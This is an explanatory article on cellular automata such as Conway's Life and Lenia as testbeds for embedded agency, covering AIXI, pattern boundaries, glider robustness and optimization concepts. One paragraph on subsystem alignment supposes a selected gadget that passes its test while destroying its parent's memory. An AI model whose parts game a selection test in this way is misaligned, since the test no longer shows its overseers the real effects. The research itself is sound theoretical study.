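# Cellular automata as testbeds for embedded agency and conflict between agents

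## Cellular automata, artificial life and the embedded agent

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together in steps. One fixed rule sets each cell's next state, based only on its current state and those of its near neighbours. The mathematician John von Neumann designed the first cellular automaton around 1950, with 29 possible states per cell, to work out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Cellular automata have since become a standard tool of artificial life, the field that studies living things by building lifelike systems, mostly in software.

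Cellular automata also interest theorists of agency, who ask what it takes for a system to perceive, choose and pursue goals. Anything that acts in a cellular automaton is a pattern of cells, governed by the same rule as the cells around it, with no built-in boundary or private memory. Most formal theories of rational choice instead assume that an agent stands outside its world, receives observations and sends back actions. Bacteria, people and robots all live inside the world they act on, so studying a grid small enough to inspect completely might show where these theories fail.

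### Cells, states and one local rule

Four ingredients specify almost any cellular automaton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012):

- a lattice of identical cells, in one dimension or more;
- a finite set of states, Σ, with each cell in exactly one state at a time;
- a neighbourhood, meaning the fixed set of *n* nearby cells that can affect a cell's next state (the cell itself may count among them);
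- a transition function φ: Σⁿ → Σ, which takes the states in the neighbourhood and returns the cell's next state.

Usually every cell updates at the same time. In the encyclopedia's first example, students sit in a row, and each wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her wears one now. If only a student in the middle of the row starts with a hat, the two students beside her wear hats at the next class. At the class after that there are still two hats, each one seat further out, and then there are four. No student follows a plan for the whole row, but an intricate pattern of nested triangles builds up over time.

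Conway's Game of Life, or Life, dates from 1970 and is the best-known cellular automaton. Each cell in its square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The rule is easy to follow by hand, for example with three live cells in a row on an empty grid. Below, each number is a cell's count of live neighbours, and an asterisk marks each live cell.

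```
1    2    3    2    1
1    1*   2*   1*   1
1    2    3    2    1
```

The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The end cells have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each have three live neighbours, so both come alive. No other dead cell has three, so the row becomes a column. The same rules turn the column back into the row one step later. This pattern, called the blinker, repeats every two steps. It is also fragile, because deleting any one of the three starting cells leaves the grid empty after a single step.

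### Gliders, eaters, guns and ash

Some shapes in Life never change. A block, four live cells in a square, is stable because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no cell outside it has more than two. Other shapes travel, such as the glider, which has five live cells and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of adjacent cells, so no influence can cross the grid faster than one cell per step. A glider moves at a quarter of that speed. An event in one corner can therefore affect a pattern in the opposite corner only after its influence has crossed the cells between them.

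*Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts that people use to build larger machines. The eater is a stable pattern of seven cells that destroys gliders and other objects that run into it on the right path. The collision disturbs one corner of the eater, which then recovers, while the rest holds still. A glider gun produces gliders at regular intervals. Bill Gosper's original gun uses two "queen bees", patterns that turn round every 15 steps and leave debris behind. Placed so that they interact, they release one glider every 30 steps for ever. Gosper's gun was the first known pattern that grows without limit.

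A random starting grid, which enthusiasts call a soup, goes through a burst of chaotic activity and then settles into ash, a scatter of blocks, blinkers and other small stable or oscillating objects. Catagolue, a distributed computing project, had run more than 450 trillion soups by late 2023 and counted over 12 quadrillion objects in their ash, roughly 27 per soup. Repeating patterns in the ash mostly have period 2, sometimes 3 and occasionally 15. People had to search for most of the patterns with other periods. Brown and colleagues found the last missing periods, 19 and 41, more than fifty years after Conway published the rule. Deliberate design therefore produces a much wider range of patterns in Life than chance does, but a designed pattern that leaves its prepared area will run into ash almost at once.

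The rule refers only to single cells and counts of neighbours, not to gliders, eaters or guns. "Glider" is an observer's name for a shape that persists even though, after enough steps, it contains none of its original cells.

### What it means that Life can compute anything

Life is a universal computer. For any program and input, some starting pattern will run the program as it evolves, and an observer who knows the encoding can read the output off the grid. Berlekamp, Conway and Guy proved this by showing that Life patterns can do the three things a digital computer requires: store data, move it on a common clock, and combine it in logic gates. A Stanford University (2001) web page explains the simplest gate, the NOT gate. The data is a stream of gliders, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and a glider gun fires across the stream at a right angle. Each glider in the input collides with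 one from the gun and both vanish, leaving a gap in the output, while each gap in the input lets the gun's glider pass through.

People have built such machines in full. *Universal computer*, a page on LifeWiki, the hobbyists' encyclopedia of Life, mentions Paul Rendell's Turing machine of 2000, Paul Chapman's universal computer of 2002 and a 32-bit computer from the end of 2024. Life also has universal constructors, which are patterns that can build other patterns from a stored description.

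Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because Life is universal, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary Life pattern will ever die out either. Often the only way to learn what a pattern does is to run it.

Because Life is universal, it can run any decision procedure that a computer can run, but universality doesn't guarantee that an agent built in Life would survive. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint points out that a computer in Life will stop working if almost any of its live cells flips off at any time. The universality proof also assumes a clean grid around the machine. An agent on an otherwise random grid would need to sense, move and repair itself while ash and stray gliders struck it. Movement is also hard, because a large machine in Life moves by rebuilding itself somewhere else.

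### The agent outside the world

These problems don't arise in the usual theory of agents, which is dualist. It models the agent as separate from the world and connected to it only through fixed input and output channels. The standard comparison is a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but whose brain the game cannot rewrite.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the pure case. It is a mathematical ideal of a learner that maximises reward in an unknown environment, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its choice of action at step *k* as

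$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer and *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum runs over every program that would turn the actions *a* into the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each program has weight 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count most. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the environment might send back and pick the best action at each step up to the last step, *m*.

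The actions enter this formula only as inputs to *q*. A program *q* may describe a world that contains computers, but the arg max, which is outside that world, determines AIXI's next action. AIXI also could not fit inside one of its own hypotheses, because every *q* is computable and AIXI is not. A computable version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers but keeps the same separation between agent and world.

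Separating the agent from its environment in this way leaves out three things. The first is the agent's own code. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. The second is the physical cost of thinking. A real processor takes time and gives off heat, which can disturb its own memory or whatever it is trying to measure. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that AIXI gets the top score on a well-known formal measure of intelligence that ignores the resources an agent needs. The third is the agent's vulnerability, since none of AIXI's hypotheses includes its own end.

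Defenders of AIXI can fairly reply that, with enough observations and perhaps a mirror, it could learn an excellent model of the machine it runs on, including what a cosmic ray would do to that machine's memory. But its formula would still assume that it can choose freely at every later step, whatever happens to the machine. AIXI would give up no reward to protect the memory unless past damage had happened to come before low rewards, and it couldn't learn from fatal damage because it would have no later steps.

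Several theorists have tried to make AIXI part of the environment it acts in. In the most extreme of Orseau and Ring's models, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, which puts it in almost the same position as a pattern in Life. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. They study a smaller change to AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and show that this agent can fail to learn even a trivial environment that echoes each action back. However, their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and an agent that chooses its own might never produce the sequence that causes the failure.

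Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in the same direction in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, so an agent that learns about its own behaviour also gains evidence about others that run similar programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short descriptions always produces some link of this kind, because a universe whose inhabitants share code takes fewer bits to describe. But their framework still defines a universe as a sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so it assumes an interface between agent and world that a cellular automaton does not supply.

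### Four problems of embedded agency

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant write that such an agent therefore has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the environment's. They group the resulting difficulties under four headings, but warn that all four are aspects of a single problem.

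**Decision theory** must explain what it means to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the world. The starting cells in Life already determine whether a computer on the grid will send its next glider left or right, so "what would happen if it went right" may describe a history that the rule never produces from that start. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can lead an agent to choose badly. Their agent knows its own source code, must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the five yields $5 and taking the ten yields $0. It then takes the five, which makes the claim about the ten true, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition is always true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that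 can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P, so the proof exists, and the agent always takes the five if it has enough time to search.

The problem of **embedded world-models** is how an agent can represent a world that is bigger than its representation. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the task as inferring, from sensory data, a universe that contains and computes the agent. On a grid, a memory bank of a thousand cells cannot record the state of a million cells, and in practice each stored bit occupies many cells. Standard Bayesian learning assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true world, but an agent on the grid cannot hold a hypothesis that describes its world in full detail. Writing down a prediction also changes the world, because it alters the cells that store the prediction.

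**Robust delegation** is the problem of building a successor, or becoming one, without losing the original goal. On a grid, for example, a constructor might assemble a computer larger than itself to finish clearing an area, but it cannot work out in advance everything the larger machine will do. Demski and Garrabrant count an agent's own future self among its successors. From the agent's perspective, building a helper that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping those goals over time.

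**Subsystem alignment** covers conflict between an agent's parts. For example, a pattern on a grid might search through small gadgets for one that removes ash quickly and install the fastest, which then removes the pattern's memory too. The gadget passed the selection test because the test contained no memory cells.

### How much of the agent is in the world

Researchers study such questions in systems that differ in how much of the agent is part of the simulated world, and this limits what each system can test.

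In a strict cellular automaton such as Life, an agent consists entirely of live and dead cells, including its memory, wiring and moving parts. Only the rule and the starting grid are set from outside.

Newer automata no longer restrict cells to a finite list of states, according to the International Society for Artificial Life's *Cellular Automata* (2021). Lenia, a smooth relative of Life, gives each cell a value between 0 and 1 and sums over a wide neighbourhood. A creature in Lenia is as much a part of its grid as a glider is. Neural cellular automata are a harder case. Their rule is a small neural network, the same in every cell, which researchers train until the whole grid performs a task, such as growing a given picture. Much of the pattern's ability therefore lies in the network, which is part of the grid's physics and can't be damaged when the pattern is. If two competing populations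 each run their own network, each in effect has its own physical law, which the other cannot alter.

In other worlds, such as the programming game Core War, the evolution experiment Tierra and more recent program soups, the agents are programs in shared memory. Other programs may read an agent's code, run it or, under some rules, overwrite it. The processor that carries out the instructions is outside this memory, and so, usually, is the pointer that marks which instruction comes next. An agent can therefore lose its code, but the machinery that executes code stays out of reach.

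Grid worlds whose robots have separate processors, such as Botworld, are closest to the dualist picture. A robot's body occupies a square, but its program runs in registers attached to the body, and the grid's physics plays no part in the computation. The program is exposed to the world only to the extent that the rules let other robots inspect or rewrite its registers.

Fully embedded agents are large and hard to build. A strategy that fits in a few lines of code in a robot's register requires a vast and delicate machine in Life, and nobody has evolved such a machine from a random grid. Much of the evidence about conflict and cooperation therefore comes from worlds that only partly embed the agent.

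### What a testbed has to do

A world can test a theory only if what the theory leaves out can affect what happens there. AIXI's own setting cannot test how a theory handles damage to the agent, because no percept can alter the policy. A robot grid with sealed registers cannot test this either, however lifelike the robots look. Conway's Game of Life can, because a stray glider can damage the agent.

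The world must also allow both success and failure. Experiments can't distinguish careful designs from careless ones if one misplaced cell wrecks every large machine, or if memory is protected so that no rival can reach it. Much of the skill in these experiments lies in choosing settings, such as the density of debris or the rate of random errors, that determine whether good designs do better than bad ones.

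Finally, an observer needs a way to tell success from failure, and an automaton's rule doesn't specify any goals. The usual measures of intelligence score an agent's actions against its observations, so they can't be applied where neither is marked off. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* proposes to measure influence instead, by how far a small region's starting state shapes a much larger region later on. Any pattern has a definite score on that measure, and also on a count of surviving copies. It helps to fix a deadline, because whether a pattern will *ever* fill the grid may be undecidable, but an observer can run the automaton for a million steps and check whether it has done so by then.

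Even with a deadline and a score, the experimenter still tends to think as a dualist, treating the agent as separate from its world. Demski and Garrabrant observe that decision problems look easy from outside because whoever poses them has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, and that making this division is most of the work. An experimenter who compares two patterns by placing each in the same surroundings has made this division by deciding which cells to swap.

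## Deciding which cells are the agent

Life's rule doesn't help in deciding which cells to swap, because gliders and other patterns aren't part of it. This makes it hard to state an ordinary question, such as what a glider crossing an empty grid would have done with debris in its way. A grid with debris is a different starting state, and the rule doesn't determine which of its cells, if any, are "the same glider".

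### Cutting a pattern out and pasting it elsewhere

Krakovna and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, give the question a meaning by defining an operation called instantiation. It combines an agent *p*, a context *c* and a mask *m*. All three are patterns, meaning complete lists of which cells in an infinite grid are on and which are off. The mask marks the cells that the agent takes over. The new starting grid *s* copies the agent wherever the mask is on and the context everywhere else:

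$$s(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if } m(x) \text{ is true} \\ c(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one, so the agent is pasted in with a margin of dead cells. For a glider, the mask covers 22 cells, five live and 17 dead. The example below shows a glider pasted into a context with two live cells. Asterisks mark live cells, and 1 marks a cell that the mask covers.

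```
agent          mask           context        result
. . . . . .    0 1 1 1 0 0    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
. . * . . .    0 1 1 1 1 0    . . . . . .    . . * . . .
. . . * . .    1 1 1 1 1 0    . . * . . *    . . . * . *
. * * * . .    1 1 1 1 1 0    . . . . . .    . * * * . .
. . . . . .    1 1 1 1 1 0    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
```

The mask erases one of the context's live cells and leaves the other. Without the glider, both would die at the next step. With the glider there, the remaining cell causes two extra births beside it, and the number of live cells on the grid then goes from 6 to 7, 4, 1 and 0. So this glider, which would fly forever in an empty context, is gone after four steps in this one.

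But the answer depends on the mask. If the margin had been two cells instead of one, the mask would also have erased the cell that damages the glider, and the glider would have moved away intact. One-cell padding is a sensible convention, but Life's rule doesn't require it.

A context can also contain a disturbance that affects the agent later, such as a second glider on course to hit it after a thousand steps. Krakovna and Kumar call this an embedded perturbation, and it lets them describe many disturbances without changing any cells from outside the automaton. They use instantiation to define how robustly a pattern reaches a goal and how easily a small change can give it a different goal. The same approach would work in any deterministic world that moves in discrete steps, provided there is a way to merge two of its states into a third.

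The mask does not follow a moving glider. It fixes the starting grid and is not used again. If the glider above starts in an empty context, none of its live cells is still inside the original 22 cells after twelve steps. Finding the agent again would take some kind of "un-instantiation". In the comments on their post, they told a reader who asked about moving gliders that they had not thought about this much.

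In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl explains why a glider can't be separated from its surroundings by splitting Life permanently into two interacting machines, one for the glider and one for everything else, with each machine's output serving as the other's input. Gliders form and break up, so the split would have to appear and disappear with them. The approach fails even while the glider exists. In Biehl's example, a grid contains two gliders, and the one in front is exactly what the one behind will become seventeen steps later. If a function takes the whole grid and returns "the state of the glider", either glider's state is an equally good answer, and only the grid's history distinguishes them. Biehl suggests using mathematics for systems whose connections change over time, but adds that it does not yet cover systems that appear, grow or replicate.

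### The glider as a self-maintaining individual

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer instead starts by asking what a pattern needs to persist. The idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions make the components that keep those same reactions going. Beer first examined a glider in these terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), and *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) develops the analysis in full.

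People usually describe a glider as five live cells. Beer argues that this leaves out part of it, because the five cells reach their next arrangement only if the cells touching them are dead. Those dead cells are part of the process that keeps the glider going, and they form a boundary around it. The body is therefore the same 22 cells that the default mask picks out, but Beer has a reason for choosing them. Beer finds 16 possible glider states. They are rotations and mirror images of two basic forms, the wedge and the rocket, which alternate as the glider moves.

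Twenty-four cells surround the body, and no others can affect it at the next step. Each is live or dead, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them on both forms, with the rest of the grid empty. The wedge survives 72,440 surroundings (0.43%) and the rocket survives 22,496 (0.13%); the rest destroy it. Both forms survive 1,148 of the same surroundings, so 93,788 are safe for at least one form of the glider.

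Maturana and Varela use "cognitive domain" to mean the set of all interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. Beer concedes that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and offers "domain of interactions" as a more neutral name. The glider's domain falls into six classes, which Beer labels by colour. Two surroundings belong to the same class if they turn the same glider state into the same next state.

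| Class | Form affected | Surroundings | What happens to the glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Carries on as if the grid were empty |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Reverses direction |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Keeps its direction but stays a wedge |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Reverses direction |
| Gray | Rocket | 15,456 | Carries on as if the grid were empty |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Turns through a right angle and stays a rocket |

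These numbers can also be worked out by hand from Life's rule. For the brown class, Beer draws the wedge, lays the required rocket over it and writes down how many live neighbours each cell of the new body would have. One cell that must stay dead already has three live neighbours inside the glider, enough to bring it to life, so a particular cell outside must be live to raise the count to four. Another cell that must stay dead has two live neighbours, so its neighbour outside must be dead. The remaining conditions force five more cells to be dead, allow only four arrangements of another six, and leave eleven free. That gives 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 surroundings.

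An observer can distinguish nearly 17 million surroundings, but a glider's responses distinguish only these six classes of them. None of the classes corresponds to anything like food or a predator. Every class that changes the glider's behaviour requires live cells in at least two separate places around it. This limits how gliders can affect each other, because a second glider touches the first in only one place. When two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid, either at least one of them breaks up or both continue unaffected. They can redirect each other only if there are other live cells nearby.

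Surviving one step is also much easier than surviving several, because the surroundings change too. A wedge survives one step in 72,440 surroundings, but it survives two steps in only 4,458 of them, five in 2,362 and more than ten in 2,241, which is about one in 7,500 of all possible surroundings. For small enough grids, *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out every possible life that a glider can lead, including the changes it causes in its environment.

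Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, describe the glider as a network. Each node is a process, one application of Life's rule that creates, destroys or maintains a cell's state. Each link runs from one process to another that needs its product. The full network has 352 processes and 5,912 links, and 32 of the processes only make "waste" that the glider leaves behind. An algorithm can recover the glider's shape from the links alone by fitting the processes together like jigsaw pieces. However, somebody first had to pick out a glider to trace the network.

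The same paper counts the ways to fill the 78 cells made up of the glider's body, the 24 cells around it and the 32 cells around those. About 144 quadrillion arrangements have a glider in the middle. The glider lasts another step in only about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 790. The outer 32 cells matter because a moving glider takes over cells whose states partly depend on them. But these outer cells don't touch the glider's present body, so its survival depends on cells it has no way to detect.

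Beer and colleagues admit that deciding which cells are the individual still depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as dead after any disruption to its organisation, and a definition that allowed it to re-form straight afterwards would give different numbers. Hobbyists have many ways to turn a glider round with other patterns, and the choice of definition affects how we describe the result. In every case Beer had examined by 2014, the original glider breaks up and a new one forms several steps later, so the original has died by his definition, though an engineer might say that it has turned.

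Self-maintenance is also an easy standard to meet. In *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, Turney (2021) applies it to stable and oscillating patterns as well as moving ones, so a block would qualify. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed many self-maintaining Life patterns and found that few were resilient, although some structural features improved resilience.

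### When a region of the grid has an input and an output

Beer's method begins with a pattern that someone has already noticed. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead begin with any finite set of cells and ask when it is fair to treat the set as an agent with an environment. Their theory covers every world that, like Life, is universal and runs on one local rule.

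Call the chosen cells *F*, the state of the whole grid ω, and the rule that advances it one step *T*. The set *F* has a boundary at horizon *k* if there is some other finite set of cells, *b*ᵏ(*F*), whose present contents, together with those of *F*, settle what *F* will contain *k* steps later:

$$T|_F^k\big(\omega|_F,\ \omega|_{b^k(F)}\big) = T^{(k)}(\omega)|_F$$

The left side is a function of only *F* and its boundary. The right side runs the full rule on the whole grid for *k* steps, then discards everything except *F*. Lewandowski and colleagues call a region with such a function a boundaried Markov process. "Markov" means that the present state is enough to predict the next. For a single cell in Life, the boundary is its eight neighbours at horizon 1 and 24 cells at horizon 2. For a glider's 22 cells at horizon 1, it is the ring of 24 cells that Beer varied.

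Every finite region has such a boundary, even an empty patch or half a glider, so having one doesn't make a region an agent. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore add more structure. Their embedded automaton consists of internal cells Θ, input cells *X* and output cells *Y*, with one function that updates the internal state from the input and another that produces the output. They require that *b*ᵏ(Θ) = *X* for some horizon *k*, meaning that the input cells are exactly the cells outside Θ that can affect it within *k* steps. When this holds, the automaton relates to the rest of the grid as a learner relates to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting in a partly observed world. The usual theory of agents then applies to something made entirely of cells.

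This condition is hard to meet in Life. A computer built there might read its input from gliders arriving at one port, but a stray glider from any other direction can also change its memory. The condition then fails because the designer's input cells don't cover the whole boundary. Counting the entire surrounding ring as input satisfies the condition, but then a collision that wrecks the memory counts as an observation. The definition also uses a fixed set of cells, so, like the mask, it suits a computer that stays in one place better than a moving pattern such as a glider.

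The formalism does make one limit on embedded agents precise. An automaton's memory can't exceed what its internal cells can hold, while the world around it is unbounded, so there will always be some behaviour that it can't produce. Lewandowski and colleagues want a goal that makes the best use of this limited capacity, and they propose a quantity called interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

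Here "future" is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs over the next *T* steps, "past" is the record so far, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a record. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple, and so does one that acts at random, because knowing its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that can be predicted from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score grows with capacity. They also suggest, as a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting.

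A machine that stores a long random string and plays it repeatedly is a problem for this thesis. It would score highly once it had played the string through, because the string takes a long program to produce from nothing but a very short one to copy from the past. The machine adapts to nothing, so a high score can't be enough to show adaptation.

No program can compute *K* in general, so the experiments replace it with prediction error. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is the amount by which learning reduces the error. In the test task, the agent observes only its own previous actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. Agents built from deep linear networks kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves, and deeper networks scored much higher. Agents built from ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed into actions with no predictable structure.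 Lewandowski and colleagues say unstable training might explain part of the difference.

None of these experiments took place in a cellular automaton. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life only to prove that worlds of the right kind exist, and they say they aren't proposing to program an agent in it. Their results are therefore evidence about interactivity as a training goal, but they don't show whether anyone can find a useful boundary in a grid full of debris.

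### Searching for individuals that survive obstacles

In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) searched for sturdier individuals than the glider in Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. They call a pattern a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, keeps itself together as an individual, and performs a function in its environment. The function they chose was moving through a field of obstacles.

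Hamon and colleagues' version of Lenia has two layers. One contains hand-designed obstacles that destroy any matter that enters them. The other starts with a patch of 40 by 40 cells, from which a creature may or may not develop. The creature's layer carries no signal of nearby obstacles, so an obstacle can affect the creature only by deforming its body, as if by touch.

The search adjusts the starting patch and also the 132 numbers that define the creature's layer of physics. Most random settings produce patterns that die out or spread everywhere, and even a small change can ruin a good one. Hamon and colleagues therefore made the task harder bit by bit:

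1. The search begins with 40 random settings and records where each resulting pattern ends up.
2. It picks a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached so far.
3. It takes the recorded setting that came closest to the target and improves it by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error. The error measures how much the grid after 50 steps differs from a disc at the target.
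4. It tests the improved setting on 20 arrangements of obstacles, records the result and chooses a new target. There are 120 such rounds.

During training, eight disc-shaped obstacles of radius 10 lay at random positions in one half of a 256-by-256 grid. Early targets were in the other half, which was clear, so the search first discovered patterns that hold together, then patterns that move, and then patterns that can survive a collision. When Hamon and colleagues trained without obstacles, the results were less robust, so distant targets alone don't explain the improvement.

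To pass the final test, a pattern had to remain a single stable body, travel a minimum distance and survive at least 95% of 50 obstacle courses. Each course lasted 2,000 steps, forty times as long as a training run, and had 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the pattern's path. Ten independent searches produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave moving, stable patterns and 261 passed the test. Nine of the ten searches found at least one that passed. Random search with the same computing budget tried 117,000 settings and found 30 moving patterns, of which 20 passed.

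Among patterns that moved at all, two thirds of those from random search passed, compared with just over half of those from the directed search. The directed search did better overall mainly because it found many more moving patterns, and faster ones. It found all 91 patterns that kept up a speed above 1 among obstacles, by Hamon and colleagues' measure.

They then put the ten best patterns through 45 tests not used in training, covering nine kinds of disturbance at five strengths each. The patterns survived almost every run with up to 48 obstacles, and every run in which cells updated at irregular times. They also tolerated a fair amount of random noise and worked at much smaller sizes, with some deaths at 15% of the original scale. Fast-moving obstacles killed more of them. Many simpler starting shapes, such as a small or perfectly symmetrical disc, died without forming a creature.

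Hamon and colleagues also placed several copies in one grid, although each had trained alone. Some kept their bodies separate when they met, even though the same physics governed both. The team suspects that training against uncontrolled growth also stopped them from absorbing a neighbour's matter. Others drew together and travelled as a pair, and some collisions produced a third individual.

### Agents or look-alikes?

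One experiment from the same study supports both answers to this question. Hamon and colleagues erased part of a creature's body with no obstacles present, and the creature changed direction as it grew back into shape. They conclude that it avoids obstacles in the same way, through a response of its whole body, with no part acting as a sensor or a brain.

If agency is a matter of degree, this is a modest but real case of it. The creature can register a disturbance, repair itself and carry on in a new direction, even in conditions it never met in training. Like bacteria and plants, it responds to the world without a brain. It arguably also meets the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo's requirement that a system be adaptive. Di Paolo argues that a merely self-producing system can only live or die, whereas an adaptive one also regulates itself in relation to the limits of its survival. Beer replies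 that even a glider does more than live or die, because each disturbance it survives can change which later ones it will survive. Unlike these creatures, however, a glider never repairs damage.

A sceptic can point out that the turn seems to be just regrowth seen from outside. A rubber ball also changes direction when it hits a wall, and then recovers its shape. Only the search used the target positions, and once training ends nothing in the grid represents a place the creature is trying to reach. The tests measure survival and speed, and none makes the creature choose between two actions. Much of the behaviour also comes from the tuned physics, as it does in neural cellular automata.

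The terminology also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preprint, any pattern that stayed in one piece passed the "empirical agency filter" and counted as an agent, even if it never moved. The published version calls this the "empirical stable soliton filter" (a soliton is a compact pattern that keeps its shape) and uses "agent" only for patterns that also pass the obstacle test. The counts of 486 and 261 are the same in both versions.

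Some theorists would say that the question is incomplete. Hamon and colleagues cite David Abel and others, who argue that agency exists only relative to a frame of reference, which includes a choice of boundary between the agent and the world. They also cite Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, for whom an agent is a system together with an interpretation that gives it beliefs and goals. On that view, the Lenia creatures are agents if someone can supply an interpretation that fits their behaviour. Hamon and colleagues did not try to supply one.

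These creatures hold together, heal and stay distinct from one another, which is good evidence that they are individuals. The evidence that they are agents is weaker, because springing back into shape would explain most of what they do. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding food to the world, or hazards that a creature could anticipate only by using some kind of memory. Such hazards would be a good test, because a pattern that only recovers from the most recent damage would fail it.

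## Goals and control without input and output channels

A healing Lenia creature ends up with much the same body after many different injuries. Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* defines goal-directed behaviour by this kind of convergence. In Flint's sense, an optimizing system evolves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a satellite doesn't because a push permanently changes its orbit. The definition doesn't require sensors, actions or beliefs, so it can apply to a patch of cells.

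In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar match Flint's examples with Life patterns. A block is like a bottle cap, which keeps its shape but doesn't bring about anything else. A glider is like the satellite, and an eater is like the ball in the valley. They also imagine a mobile eater that would move around the grid and consume other patterns, but nobody has built one.

### Robustness and the basin of attraction

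Krakovna and Kumar then make Flint's idea exact. Write *c*(*p*) for the starting grid that results from pasting a pattern *p* into a context *c*, and *f* for one step of Life's rule. A property *P* is any set of grids, and here it serves as the target. The pattern *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if

$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is some } n \geq 0 \text{ such that } f^{\,n}(c(p)) \in P$$

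In other words, the run reaches the target sooner or later from every context in the set. Two further definitions follow from this one:

- The **basin of attraction** of *p* for *P* is the largest set of contexts within which *p* is robust for *P*.
- The **minimal property** of *p* within *C* is the smallest target for which *p* is robust within *C*.

Let *p* be an eater, and let *C* contain every context that consists only of gliders on paths where the eater can absorb them, spaced far enough apart for it to recover after each one. Every run ends with the eater alone on the grid, so the minimal property has a single member, however many contexts *C* contains.

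Let *p* be a block, and let *C* contain other still lifes (patterns that never change) at a safe distance from it. Nothing moves, so each context produces a different final grid, and the minimal property has as many members as *C*. A glider in an empty context is robust for "one glider somewhere and nothing else", but a single stray cell in the wrong place can destroy it.

A pattern can also satisfy the definitions by accident. An isolated live cell dies at the next step, so a block in a context sprinkled with distant single cells soon ends up alone on the grid, just as the eater does. Krakovna and Kumar at first listed the empty grid as an optimizing system, but withdrew it when they saw that, by the same reasoning, every finite pattern would be one. A reader of their post compared this to two planets in a distant star system that are on course to collide. The collision will happen whatever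 people on Earth do, but those people don't cause it.

One possible fix is to run each context again without the pattern. The stray cells die with or without the block, but the gliders vanish only if the eater is there. Another gap is the lack of a measure for "small" and "large". Krakovna and Kumar consider counting grids, counting live cells and using the length of the shortest description, but don't choose one.

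### Giving a pattern a different goal

The eater pursues only one goal, but Flint also asks how easily a system could pursue a different one. Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern *p* retargetable for a set of possible goals if there is a context set *C* such that, for each goal *P*, some small change to *p* produces a pattern that is robust for *P* within *C*.

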